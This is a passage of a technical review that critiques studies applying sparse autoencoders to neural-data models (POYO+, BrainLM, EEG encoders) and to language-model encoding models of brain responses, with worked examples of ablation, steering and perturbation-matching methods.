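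## Sparse autoencoders on models of single-cell and fMRI recordings

In June 2025, Freeman and colleagues published an SAE for POYO+, which decodes calcium imaging from the mouse visual cortex. They wrote that nobody had yet applied SAEs to a transformer trained on neural data. POYO+ is a good place to start because neuroscientists understand the primary visual cortex fairly well. Many neurons there respond to stripes of a particular orientation, so researchers know roughly what a meaningful feature should look like.

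### A dictionary for POYO+

Freeman and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 192 latents on the activations between POYO+'s last cross-attention step and its linear output head. Each activation has 64 numbers in the version of POYO+ they used. They trained the SAE on activations from every type of stimulus, treating each moment separately, but analysed only recordings of the primary visual cortex during drifting gratings, which are stripes that move in one of eight directions at one of five temporal frequencies (40 combinations).

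They tried keeping between 5 and 30 latents active. The best version kept 20 and reconstructed the activations with an R² of 0.885. They then inserted the SAE into the model, so that the output head received the reconstruction instead of the original activation. Accuracy fell from about 45% to just above 40% for both direction (chance is 12.5%) and temporal frequency (chance is 20%). For running speed, R² fell by about 0.05 from 0.57.

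This five-point drop, which Freeman and colleagues call modest, removes about 15% of the model's advantage over chance for direction and 20% for temporal frequency.

Rebuilding 64 numbers from 20 active latents is also weak compression. Principal component analysis, which finds the fixed directions that capture the most variance, might do as well with 20 components. The paper reports no comparison with this or any other way of factorising the activations, so it is hard to tell how much the sparse dictionary contributes.

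### Tuning maps based on the model's own answers

To find out what each latent responds to, Freeman and colleagues mapped its activity over the 40 combinations. The obvious method is to average the latent's value over all the trials that showed a given combination. They weighted trials by the model's predicted probabilities instead. In simplified form, the entry for temporal frequency f and direction r in the map of latent i is proportional to

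Σₙ Pₙ(f) · Pₙ(r) · exp|zᵢ(n)|,

where zᵢ(n) is the latent's value on trial n, and Pₙ(f) and Pₙ(r) are the probabilities that POYO+ gives to that frequency and direction. The final maps use trials where the model gave at least one answer a probability above 50%.

If a latent is active on ten trials, all with stripes moving at 180°, and the model confidently mistakes six of them for 0°, the map will show the latent as tuned mainly to 0°. Mistakes like this may be common in a model that is right about 45% of the time, although probably less so on confident trials. The maps therefore show which answers the model gives when a latent is active, which is useful for understanding the decoder. Freeman and colleagues interpret them as receptive fields, the stimuli a unit responds to, but for that they would need to redraw the maps with the true directions and frequencies.

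They also measured how selective the latents were by calculating the fraction of combinations in which each exceeded a threshold. The median fraction was 0.4 for SAE latents and 0.9 for the original 64 units. In one cluster, 14 latents responded only to stripes moving at 270°, while a cluster of 18 original units responded much more broadly.

With a median of 0.4, a typical latent still covers 16 of the 40 combinations. TopK also produces some of the difference automatically. At any moment it sets at least 172 of the 192 latents to zero, whereas an original unit almost always has some nonzero value, and the maps ignore the sign of that value. An SAE with random dictionary directions would have just as many zeros, so comparing the two SAEs would show how much of the gain in selectivity comes from what the trained one learned.

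### Removing the latents for one direction

The ablation experiment on grating direction is stronger evidence. Freeman and colleagues selected the latents whose maps were most active at 0°, set them to zero and passed the result to the output head. Accuracy at 0° fell substantially, while accuracy at the other directions barely changed. The result held across 12 independently trained SAEs. Because the ablation lowered POYO+'s own accuracy, it is evidence that the model uses these latents when the SAE is inserted.

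However, the way they chose the latents made this result likely. Only a linear head comes after the SAE, so removing latent i lowers the logit for direction t by exactly

zᵢ · (wₜ · dᵢ),

where wₜ is the head's row for that direction and dᵢ is the latent's dictionary direction. Latents that are active when the model answers 0° will tend to be those that push it towards 0°, and the maps pick out these latents. The same formula offers a simpler way to interpret them. A researcher could pass each dictionary direction through the head and see which grating direction it favours, with no need for a map.

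The paper doesn't report removing the same number of randomly chosen latents, or making a different edit of the same size. The stable accuracy at the other seven directions is a partial control, since general damage to the activation would probably have lowered those scores too. But without a random ablation, there is no baseline for judging the size of the drop at 0°.

### Do latents represent cell types?

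Each mouse's genetic line determines which type of neuron its recordings show. Freeman and colleagues focused on two inhibitory types, Vip and Sst neurons, named after the signalling molecules they produce. They trained linear probes to identify the type, and the probes did only slightly worse on the SAE's latents than on the original activations. They also found individual latents that responded selectively to one type.

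When Freeman and colleagues removed the latents most closely associated with Sst neurons, a probe's accuracy at recognising Sst recordings fell from 0.73 to 0.56. Its accuracy for Vip didn't change significantly. They describe this as causal evidence, but POYO+ itself has no output for cell type. They had selected these latents because a similar probe gave them reliably positive weights, so removing them was bound to lower the probe's accuracy. The experiment shows that a limited set of latents encodes much of the information about Sst neurons, but not that POYO+ uses it. To test that, they could have removed the same latents and checked whether the model became worse at predicting grating direction in Sst mice.

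Some of the information about cell type may also have an uninteresting source. According to Azabou and colleagues, the activation that reaches the output head is

y = τₖ + s_ℓ + (information gathered from the summary tokens),

where τₖ is a learned vector for the task and s_ℓ is a learned vector for the recording session. The SAE therefore decomposes a sum that directly includes a label for the session. If sessions from Sst mice have similar vectors, perhaps because they contain similar numbers of neurons, a latent could identify Sst recordings without responding to anything the neurons did during the trial. Subtracting s_ℓ before training the SAE would be an easy check, as would training a probe on s_ℓ alone.

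Freeman and colleagues kept each session entirely in either the training or the test data for the probe, and write that this prevents leakage across animals. Some leakage may remain, because some mice contributed more than one session with drifting gratings. Splitting the data by mouse would rule this out, as it would for the earlier probe by Azabou and colleagues.

### A comparison with known biology

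Freeman and colleagues also tested whether the latents matched a known difference between the two cell types. They expected Vip neurons to be more strongly tuned to direction than Sst neurons and to be suppressed by many directions. They therefore predicted that, in a linear probe for grating direction, Vip-associated latents would have weights that were larger in magnitude and more negative. The prediction held consistently across eight independently trained SAEs.

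A negative weight means that the latent's activity is evidence against a direction, not that the direction suppresses a neuron. A latent that is active only for stripes at 270° would tend to have a positive weight for 270° and negative weights for the other seven directions, so counting negative weights could pick up narrow tuning even without suppression. The paper also gives inconsistent significance thresholds for assigning latents to cell types, with 0.01 in the main text and 0.05 in the appendix.

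Studies disagree about how strongly Vip neurons prefer particular directions of motion. The expectation used in the comparison comes from Millman, Ocker and colleagues (2020), in *VIP interneurons in mouse primary visual cortex*, who found that Vip neurons respond strongly to low-contrast motion from front to back and are suppressed by other directions and contrasts. *Cortex-wide response mode of VIP-expressing inhibitory neurons by reward and punishment* reports very broad tuning to drifting gratings in lightly anaesthetised mice. On an index where 0 means no preferred direction, Vip neurons scored 0.16 and pyramidal cells, the main excitatory type, scored 0.34. Differences in contrast and anaesthesia might explain the disagreement, but the better reference for POYO+ would be the tuning of the Vip and Sst neurons in its own recordings, which researchers can measure directly.

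### A dictionary for an fMRI model

An anonymous model card, *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations*, describes a dictionary for the 13-million-parameter version of BrainLM, the fMRI foundation model. The data are resting-state scans of young adults from the Human Connectome Project. The card accompanies a paper submitted for double-blind review and lists the dictionary's specifications but no findings about individual latents.

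| | POYO+ dictionary | BrainLM dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Calcium imaging, mouse | Resting-state fMRI, human |
| Numbers per activation | 64 | 512 |
| Latents | 192 | 4,096 |
| Active latents per token | 20 | 32 on average |
| Share of latents active at once | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Variance unexplained | 11.5% | 8.1% |

This is much stronger compression than in POYO+, with one active latent for every 16 numbers instead of one for every three. After training, 3,781 of the 4,096 latents were alive. The training set had only 499,000 tokens, and seed dependence is a problem even for SAEs trained on far more data. Anyone who names a latent in this dictionary should first check that it reappears when they retrain the SAE with a different seed.

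The researchers split the participants more carefully than many studies do. Before any interpretability work began, they set aside 280 of the 936 people and trained the SAE only on the other 656. As the card notes, if the SAE had been trained on everyone, its features would have been tested on people already in its training data. However, the Human Connectome Project includes relatives, and the card doesn't specify whether families were kept on the same side of the split.

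The card says that the accompanying paper uses the dictionary to break down BrainLM's prediction of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, "in closed form". It doesn't give the formula, but the calculation is simple if the prediction is linear in a person's average activation h̄. Leaving out scaling constants,

prediction = c + w · h̄ = c′ + Σᵢ z̄ᵢ(w · dᵢ) + w · ē,

where w holds the predictor's weights, c and c′ are constants, z̄ᵢ is the latent's average value over the person's tokens and ē is the average reconstruction error. No ablations are needed. If w · dᵢ is 10 points for some latent, and its average value is 0.5 in one person and 0.2 in another, the latent accounts for 3 points of the difference between their predicted scores.

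The last term could matter more than the 8.1% in the table suggests. That figure is the unexplained share of all variation between tokens, most of which may come from changes over time within each scan. If differences between people's averages made up only 5% of the variation, the SAE could miss all of them and still leave just 8.1% unexplained. A decomposition of this kind should therefore include the size of w · ē alongside the latents' contributions.

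It also matters how accurate the prediction is. In *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues (2026) used larger versions of BrainLM to predict a broad cognition score, derived from 58 behavioural measures, for 955 people from the same project. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.050 for the 111-million-parameter model and 0.003 for the 650-million-parameter one. A regression on functional connectivity, the correlations between the activity of each pair of brain regions, reached 0.393.

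These results may not carry over to the 13-million-parameter model or to fluid intelligence alone, and the card doesn't report the accuracy of the model's prediction. Accuracy matters because a linear decomposition works equally well on a useless prediction. If predicted and measured scores had a correlation near zero, the latents with the largest contributions would explain why the model gives people different scores, but not why people differ in intelligence.

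Marraffini and colleagues attribute the poor results to BrainLM's training goal. Much of the variance in fMRI comes from heartbeat, breathing, head movement and scanner drift, so training a model to reconstruct the signal strongly pushes it to represent these. BrainLM's reconstructions partly preserved the relations between pairs of regions but largely destroyed those among three regions. When the researchers fine-tuned the model with a loss that protects these relations, its reconstructions predicted cognition about as well as ordinary functional connectivity did.

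An SAE is likely to add to this problem, because it also learns by reconstruction and so favours whatever varies most in the activations. It could miss a feature that predicts intelligence but contributes little variance, leaving that feature in the reconstruction error. Head movement could take up many latents, and it might predict test scores if people who find it hard to lie still also do worse on the tests. Researchers should therefore compare the latents with measured head movement and breathing before giving them psychological names.

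### Sparse models of the recording itself

Researchers can also skip the network and fit a sparse model directly to the brain data. Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, introduced a method of this kind called DUNL. It treats a neuron's activity as a sum of short, repeated responses to events. Each type of response has a kernel, which gives its shape over time, and each event has an amplitude, which gives its strength. For spikes, the expected firing rate at time t is

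rate(t) = f(a + Σₖ Σₑ xₖₑ · hₖ(t − tₑ)),

where a is the baseline, hₖ is kernel k, tₑ is the time of event e, and xₖₑ is the amplitude of that kernel's response to the event. The function f converts the sum into a valid rate.

For example, a kernel might have the values 2 and 1 at successive time steps. An event with amplitude 3 adds 6 and then 3. If another event with amplitude 1 follows one step later, it adds 2 and then 1, so the total is 6, 5 and 1. DUNL has to recover the separate events from totals like these.

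DUNL's encoder does this with an iterative search. Each step is one layer of the network, and every layer uses the same kernels as the decoder. *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice*, which applies DUNL to neurons in the olfactory cortex, uses 100 steps. By repeating the steps, DUNL can correct each amplitude for the overlap with other responses. An ordinary SAE encoder makes only one pass, which is why it measured alpha and a muscle twitch at half their strength in the two-dimensional example.

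Tolooshams and colleagues applied DUNL to spikes from 40 dopamine neurons in mice. The mice received drops of liquid of different sizes, either without warning or 1.5 seconds after an odour that did not indicate the drop's size. DUNL received the times of the odours and rewards, but not the reward sizes. It learned one kernel for the odour and two for the reward.

The amplitude of one reward kernel was almost the same for every reward size, but it depended on whether the mouse had expected the reward. Tolooshams and colleagues interpret this amplitude as salience, or how noticeable the event was. The other kernel's amplitude rose with reward size, and they interpret it as value. This second amplitude tracked reward size better than the usual measure, the average firing rate over 600 milliseconds after the reward. The separation between salience and value also appeared when they learned the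 kernels for each neuron individually, and when they used less than 8% of the data.

This is good evidence that one part of the response varies with reward size and another mostly doesn't. It is weaker evidence that there are exactly two parts, because the researchers chose the number of reward kernels in advance. The results were less clear in calcium imaging of 56 dopamine neurons, where the signal from the odour hadn't faded by the time the reward arrived. In those recordings, DUNL tracked reward size better than a simple average only when the researchers summed all the reward amplitudes.

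NLDisco (Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina, *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery*) is closer to the SAEs used on language models. It trains sparse encoder-decoder models on the recordings themselves to find latents that match behaviour or the environment. It recovered the true features of an artificial dataset. *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments* (Costa, Matias and colleagues, 2025) also applies SAEs to recordings, in this case fluorescence signals from dopamine axons in mice behaving naturally.

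### Choosing what to decompose

A DUNL kernel describes a pattern in the recorded activity. It can't show what a brain decoder relies on, because the analysis doesn't include one. Removing the value kernel would make DUNL's reconstruction worse, but would not show that the mouse uses the signal to learn about rewards. To test that, an experimenter would have to change the neurons' activity and observe the mouse's behaviour.

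A latent in POYO+ represents something the network computed from the recording, the session vector and what it learned from other mice. Ablating the latent can show whether the network depends on it, which matters if a clinic wants to know why a brain decoder fails for one patient. But ablation can't show that the brain performs a similar computation. The pattern the latent represents might not exist in the recording, because the network could have produced it by combining neural activity with the session vector.

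When the question is about neurons, researchers can avoid this extra step by fitting a sparse model directly to the recording. Decomposing a trained network may still have an advantage when each recording is small. Because the recorded cells change between sessions, a dictionary fitted to one session wouldn't transfer directly to another. POYO+ converts all its sessions into activations with the same 64 dimensions, so researchers can train a single SAE on all of them to look for patterns too rare to find in one mouse.

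Researchers can then test any such pattern in the original recordings. For a Vip latent in POYO+, they could take mice they had not used to select the latent and find the moments when it is most active. If Vip neurons brighten or dim more at those moments than at other moments with the same grating, the latent probably reflects their activity. Otherwise, it may come from the session vector or something else that differs between recordings.

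## Sparse autoencoders on EEG foundation models

Clinical EEG recordings come with facts about the patient, such as age, medication and whether a clinician called the recording abnormal, but scalp EEG has nothing like the orientation tuning that Freeman and colleagues could compare their POYO+ latents with. In May 2026, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues used the patient information to examine SAEs trained on SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM, and then tried to edit one property without disturbing another. In September 2026, Cao, Li and Zhu examined a common way of naming latents, which is to remove something from the signal and see which latents change (*From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*). They found that in EEG most of the change in the latents can come from how much the signal was altered.

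### Dictionaries for three encoders

The recordings came from the same 3,036 children and adults as those used for the spectral decoder, and lasted 34 minutes on average. About 30% were abnormal, and three-quarters of those contained epileptiform discharges. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on every layer of the encoders after they had been fine-tuned to separate normal from abnormal recordings. A latent that strongly indicates abnormality may therefore have come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

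Seven dictionary sizes were tried for each layer. A dictionary with expansion factor E has E times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and k = 8E latents are active for each token. SleepFM's activations have 128 dimensions, so at E = 8 its dictionary has 1,024 latents, with 64 active for each token. The same expansion factor gives LaBraM 1,600 latents and REVE 4,096.

To choose a dictionary size, they tested which latents were associated with abnormality, age group, sex, psychiatric medication or anti-seizure medication. They called a latent separable if it was associated with one of these labels, entangled if it was associated with several, and dead if it was inactive or uninformative about all of them. They scored each dictionary by subtracting its share of dead latents from its share of separable ones, and picked the one with the highest score. E = 8 scored highest in 15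 of REVE's 22 layers and two of SleepFM's three, but in only three of LaBraM's 12.

A latent that responds perfectly to blinks would count against a dictionary under this rule, because blinking is not one of the five labels. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues acknowledge that their method verifies concepts and doesn't discover them.

Thapa, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2*, repeated the analysis on SleepFM's successor, this time with a larger list of labels and without fine-tuning the encoder. They compared its latents with sleep stages, brief events such as spindles, demographics, the severity of sleep apnoea and 16 disease labels. At every dictionary size, most latents still matched none of these groups.

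In the smallest dictionaries, a substantial share of the latents that matched something spanned two or more groups, and this share fell steadily as the dictionaries grew. Thapa and colleagues conclude that entanglement in a small dictionary comes from its limited capacity, not from the encoder. This seems likely, but their larger dictionaries also had more active latents per token, so size may not be the only reason the share fell.

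The counts also depend on how researchers group the labels. In this scheme, a latent that responds to both stroke and high blood pressure counts as separable, because both are diseases. A latent that responds to both pauses in breathing and apnoea severity counts as entangled, even though doctors measure apnoea severity by counting those pauses.

### How much a good reconstruction shows

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues replaced each layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well a classifier could still separate normal from abnormal recordings. The table gives the AUROC for the intact model, followed by the AUROC with reconstructed activations, averaged over layers.

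| Encoder | Numbers per activation | Active latents at E = 8 | Intact model | With SAE | Largest loss at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepFM | 128 | 64 | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.005 |
| REVE | 512 | 64 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.006 |
| LaBraM | 200 | 64 | 0.939 | 0.933 | 0.017 |

These losses are small, but the test is easy to pass. A linear classifier's output depends on an activation h only through w · h, where w is the classifier's weight vector. At the last layer, a reconstruction could be wrong in every direction perpendicular to w without changing the AUROC. At earlier layers, the reconstruction must preserve more of the activation, because later layers compute with it. But LaBraM averages 1,140 tokens for each one-minute window, so errors that differ from token to token will partly cancel.

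SleepFM's dictionary is also barely sparse, with one active latent for every two numbers in an activation. At E = 16 there would be as many active latents as numbers, enough in principle to rebuild any activation exactly, so accurate reconstruction would be little evidence that the activations consist of a few meaningful parts. REVE's result is more informative because 64 latents represent 512 numbers. For REVE, as for POYO+, a comparison with principal components or random directions would still be needed to show how much the learned dictionary adds.

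The paper is also unclear about which classifier was tested. Its text describes the fine-tuned model's own head, but its table and figure describe a linear probe on averaged activations. If it was a probe, the experiment shows that abnormality can still be decoded from the reconstruction, but not that the model's own predictions are preserved.

### Measuring a selective edit

The steering experiments test whether one property can be removed from the activations while another is left intact. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues fit a linear classifier for the target property to the activations and take its direction v. They rank the latents by |v · dᵢ|, which measures how closely v aligns with each latent's dictionary direction dᵢ. They then set the highest-ranked latents to their average values in a chosen group, such as normal recordings when the goal is to make abnormal recordings look normal.

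Two linear probes measure the effect, one for the target property and one for an off-target property that should survive. The researchers train both probes on unedited reconstructions and then keep them fixed. If f is the fraction of latents they have clamped, the area between the two curves is

Δ = ∫₀¹ [AUROC_off-target(f) − AUROC_target(f)] df.

They repeat the procedure with latents in random order and subtract the average result:

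excess selectivity = Δ(ranked) − average Δ(random).

Suppose the two probes give these invented scores:

| Fraction clamped | Ranked: target | Ranked: off-target | Random: target | Random: off-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ½ | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the ranked order, the gap between the curves is 0 at the start, 0.20 halfway and 0 at the end. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.10. The random order has a largest gap of 0.04 and an area of 0.02, so the excess selectivity is 0.08. If the off-target probe had also fallen to 0.60 halfway, the ranked area would have been 0 and the excess −0.02.

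Subtracting the random result matters because the probes rarely start with the same score. If the abnormality probe starts at 0.95 and the sex probe at 0.65, the area is positive before any edit.

A high score is still evidence that the model encodes a property, not that the model uses that property. The probes are applied directly to the edited reconstruction, so the measurement doesn't depend on what the encoder's later layers do with it. As with the cell-type latents in POYO+, editing latents chosen with one classifier for the target is also likely to do some damage to another classifier for the same target. Because the probes stay fixed, a falling probe score shows only that the original readout no longer works. A newly trained probe might still recover the property from other directions.

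Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues also judged whether an edit was "selective" by its effect on only one off-target property. They used age when the target was abnormality, and abnormality for every other target. An edit that removed age and spared abnormality could also have removed sleep stage without changing the score.

### What could be steered

| Result | Probe before editing | Excess selectivity | Examples |
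|---|---|---|---|
| Selectively steerable | Accurate | High | Abnormality and age in SleepFM's layers 2 and 3; anti-seizure medication in LaBraM's last layer |
| Encoded but entangled | Accurate | Near zero | Abnormality in REVE; age in LaBraM's layer 4; psychiatric medication in SleepFM's layer 1 |
| Weakly encoded | AUROC below 0.7 | Uninformative | Sex in all three encoders |

In the LaBraM and SleepFM examples in the middle row, both probes collapsed. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues call this a "wrecking ball" because the edit removes the target only by damaging the whole activation. Measuring only the target would have made the removal look successful.

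Perhaps the most surprising result is that an edit in LaBraM's last layer could weaken information about anti-seizure medication while largely sparing information about abnormality. Most people who take these drugs have epilepsy, so one would expect the two to be hard to separate.

The encoders may contain more information about sex than the weak result suggests, because the probes were given the SAE's reconstructions, which may have lost some of it. Comparing these probes with probes on the original activations would show whether any was lost.

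Age and abnormality are the pair that matters most in the clinic. If a model can't separate them, it may classify a recording as abnormal partly because of the patient's age. Suppose a layer has two independent numbers, x and y, with equal variance. Age depends on x alone, and the model's abnormality score is 0.8x + 0.6y. Setting x to its average removes all information about age, but it also removes 64% of the variance in the abnormality score (0.8² = 0.64). If the two directions overlap, no choice of latents can avoid this loss.

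Slow waves are normal in young children but can be a sign of disease in adults, so the overlap could come from a biological signal that age and abnormality share. Age and abnormality may also have been correlated in these patients, in which case the fitted directions would overlap even if the encoder kept the two properties apart. Repeating the analysis with normal and abnormal groups of the same ages would help to distinguish these explanations. The dictionary could also contribute, given what Thapa and colleagues found about small dictionaries.

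Not all EEG models show this entanglement. Both age and abnormality could be edited selectively in SleepFM's later layers. Thapa and colleagues found that in SleepFM-2, the average SAE activity patterns for different concepts were mostly distinct. Pairs from different groups, such as a demographic property and a disease, had an average cosine similarity of 0.04. The patterns for seven diseases were much more alike, at 0.55, and those for atrial fibrillation and heart failure reached 0.82. These diseases tend to occur in the same patients and become more common with age, so the similarity could reflect either a shared effect on sleep or the patients' age and other illnesses.

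*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) points out that accuracy can depend on features that are tied to individual people and happen to vary with the label in one cohort, even when each person's recordings are all kept in one part of the data.

### Turning an edit back into a spectrum

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues also passed edited activations through their spectral decoder, which recovers amplitude but not phase. They edited SleepFM's layer 2 activations for an abnormal adult recording that had too much slow activity and a weak alpha peak. Clamping 104 latents to their averages in normal recordings reduced the slow activity and began to restore the alpha peak. Clamping 164 brought the decoded spectrum within the normal range from 0.5 to 45 Hz.

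The direction of these changes makes medical sense, but some of the improvement is automatic, because clamping every latent would turn any recording into the normal average. In this example, clamping 16% of the latents (164) was enough. A matching curve for 164 randomly chosen latents would show whether that is a small number. That number is already more than twice the 64 latents active for any one token, so the edited activation is unlike anything the SAE normally produces.

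### When one edit is larger than the other

Cao and colleagues filtered the alpha band, here 8–12 Hz, out of the recording and measured how the latents responded. They did the same with a control band of equal width, 30–34 Hz. A much larger change in the latents after alpha removal would suggest, but not prove, that they represent alpha.

They used two EEG models, CBraMod and REVE, and an image model, DINOv3, which received each EEG trial as a picture with one row per channel. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on early, middle and late layers, using datasets of imagined movement, mental arithmetic and imagined speech, for a total of 27 combinations of model, dataset and depth.

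For each latent j, they calculated fⱼ, the fraction of tokens on which it is active. Their measure is

R = meanⱼ |fⱼ(alpha removed) − fⱼ(intact)| / meanⱼ |fⱼ(control removed) − fⱼ(intact)|.

The absolute values are necessary because a TopK SAE always has the same number of active latents. Whenever one latent becomes active, another becomes inactive, so the signed changes average to zero. Some of the measured response may therefore just be latents displacing one another.

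Alpha removal had the larger effect in all 27 combinations, including the nine with DINOv3, which was never trained on EEG. The average R was 7.33. But EEG is much stronger at 10 Hz than at 32 Hz, so the alpha filter also changed the recording more. The distance between the original and filtered signals was 3.4 to 8.3 times as large for alpha as for the control, depending on the dataset.

To correct for this, Cao and colleagues made the two edits equally large in every trial. For a signal x and its filtered version x′, they measured the distortion

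D = ‖x − x′‖² / ‖x‖².

They then mixed the more distorted version with the original signal until its distortion matched that of the other version. If D is the larger distortion and D* the smaller, the mixture contains a fraction λ = √(D*/D) of the filtered signal.

For example, suppose a trial contains an alpha wave of amplitude 8 and a control wave of amplitude 1. Removing the alpha wave completely causes 64 times as much distortion as removing the control wave completely. The matched alpha edit therefore has λ = √(1/64) = ⅛. It lowers the alpha wave only from 8 to 7, so both edits subtract a wave of amplitude 1. In the real data, the typical λ for alpha was 0.12 for imagined movement, 0.15 for mental arithmetic and 0.36 for imagined speech.

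After matching, the average R fell from 7.33 to 1.42. R was above one in 19 of the 27 combinations, and its median was 1.24. Most, but not all, of the apparent preference for alpha disappeared.

| Model | Imagined movement | Mental arithmetic | Imagined speech | All nine combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 1.12 | 1.02 | 2.10 | 1.41 |
| REVE | 1.62 | 1.46 | 2.36 | 1.81 |
| DINOv3 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.39 | 1.02 |

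The table averages the three depths that Cao and colleagues list for each model and dataset. Much of the remaining preference comes from imagined speech. Without that dataset, the overall average is 1.15, and R is above one in 10 of 18 combinations. Imagined speech is also the only dataset in which the same people appear in both the training and test data, but nothing in the experiment shows that this is the reason. REVE has the most consistent preference. Its R is above one in all nine combinations and is highest in the late layers for every dataset.

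The test groups are too small to show how far this generalises. They contain two people for imagined movement, four for mental arithmetic and 15 for imagined speech. Cao and colleagues resampled these people and obtained an interval of 1.29 to 1.49 for the average R. They describe the interval as a measure of stability within these groups, not a confidence interval for new people. The imagined-movement group has only three possible samples: the first person twice, the second person twice, or one of each. Each matched result also comes from a single trained SAE.

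### What counts as the same size

Two edits matched on one measure of size can still differ on another. In the example, both edits subtract a wave of amplitude 1. But a wave's power grows with the square of its amplitude, so the alpha band loses 15 units of power, falling from 64 to 49, while the control band loses only 1, which is all it had.

Cao and colleagues show how much this choice matters by dividing each response to the full-strength edits by the size of the edit. Dividing by the distance between the signals gives an average R of 1.32, close to the matched result. Dividing by the power removed gives 0.28, with none of the 27 combinations above one, which would suggest that the latents prefer the control band. Direct matching is better than either correction because it doesn't assume that the response grows in proportion to the edit. However, it compares a slightly weakened alpha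 rhythm with a control band that has been removed completely, so it will miss any latent that responds only when alpha is completely removed.

### From a response to a name

Cao and colleagues distinguish three claims. Sensitivity means the latents change when someone edits the signal. Specificity means they change more for the chosen edit than for various other edits of the same size. Meaning is a stronger claim about what a particular latent represents, for instance that it is an alpha latent.

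The full-strength experiment shows only sensitivity to alpha. The matched experiment shows greater sensitivity to alpha than to one other band, but a single control band cannot establish specificity. A network that responded more to all low frequencies would give the same result, and there is some reason to suspect this. *Aperiodic and Low-Frequency Spectral Bias in Reconstruction based EEG Foundation Models* attributes the poor performance of such models on small datasets to a mismatch between their training goal and the EEG spectrum, in which a strong non-rhythmic background outweighs the weaker rhythms. REVE and CBraMod both learned by reconstruction, whereas DINOv3, whose average R is 1.02, did not learn from EEG. Matched edits at 4–8 Hz and 14–18 Hz would show whether the greater sensitivity is specific to alpha.

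Cao and colleagues also looked for latents that detect alpha specifically. They selected latents that responded more to full-strength alpha removal than to the removal of five other bands, then checked whether their activity followed alpha power in unedited trials. The correlation averaged −0.073 and was negative in 23 of 27 combinations, so these latents are not simple alpha detectors. The average absolute correlation was 0.143, compared with 0.101 for other equally active latents. This difference appeared in all 27 combinations, which suggests a real but weak connection with alpha.

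They chose these latents on the test trials and then included the same trials in the correlation, so the correlation is not an independent check. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of heart signals, avoids this problem by fixing the choice of latents before using the test data.

Edit size may also affect Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues' steering results. Their random baseline clamps the same number of latents as the ranked edit, but not necessarily by the same amount. Many randomly chosen latents will be inactive in a given recording and have averages close to zero, so clamping them changes almost nothing. If the ranked latents are more active, the ranked edit will be larger. Measuring how far each edit moves the activation and comparing the two probes at equal distances would control for this. If an edit still removed age and spared abnormality in that comparison, it would be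 much better evidence that the dictionary has separated them.

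## Using sparse features of language and vision models to predict brain responses

POYO+, BrainLM and the EEG models take brain recordings as input. An encoding model instead predicts a person's brain responses from the activations of an artificial network given the same sentences or pictures. The network learned from text, sound or images and never receives a recording, so its latents describe the stimulus. Researchers then look at which latents help predict responses in each part of the brain.

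*Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech* (2022) follows the usual procedure. Six people listened to over five hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers fitted a separate linear model to each voxel, a small cube of the brain image. If xᵢ(t) is the network's activation i at time t, the prediction for voxel v is

ŷᵥ(t) = bᵥ + Σᵢ wᵥᵢ xᵢ(t).

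Ridge regression finds the weights that minimise the squared error plus λ Σᵢ wᵥᵢ². The second term keeps the weights small, which helps when there are thousands of activations and only a few hours of data. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to a story not used in the fitting.

With ordinary dense activations, the weights are hard to interpret. Suppose a language model stores three topics (people, places and numbers) in two dimensions, along the directions from the earlier example: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2) and d₃ = (−½, −√3/2). Ridge regression gives some voxel the weights (1, 0). The topic of people may excite this voxel, since (1, 0) is d₁, or places and numbers may suppress it, since −d₂ − d₃ is also (1, 0). *Disentangling Superpositions* (Zeng and Gallant, 2025) identifies this ambiguity as the main obstacle to interpreting such models.

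With one latent per topic, the weights would be (1, 0, 0) in the first case and (0, −1, −1) in the second. Each weight then corresponds to a named topic, and the two explanations lead to different predictions. Compared with a neutral sentence, a sentence about both people and places should raise the first voxel's response and lower the second's.

### Accuracy against dense activations

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used recordings of eight people who heard 200 sentences three times each in a 7-tesla scanner. They ran the sentences through Gemma 2 2B, converted a middle layer's activations into latents with existing SAEs, and averaged each latent over the sentence. They added surprisal, the average negative log-probability that the language model gave to the sentence's tokens, as a measure of how hard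 the sentence is to process. A regression with an L1 penalty selected a few latents for each voxel, and ridge regression then fitted the final weights. A Matryoshka SAE, with an average of 18 latents per voxel, predicted responses about as well as the dense activations, while a JumpReLU SAE did somewhat worse.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used a public dataset of eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B. At GPT-2 XL's best layers, the dense activations predicted brain responses with a correlation of 0.310, and the SAE latents came within 0.01 of that.

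Zeng and Gallant convert word embeddings into sparse, non-negative combinations of learned "concept atoms". They report that the atoms predicted fMRI responses to stories as well as dense embeddings did. When Lepori and colleagues applied the published dictionary of 1,000 atoms to their own sentences, it predicted less well than Gemma's latents, perhaps because word embeddings don't vary with context.

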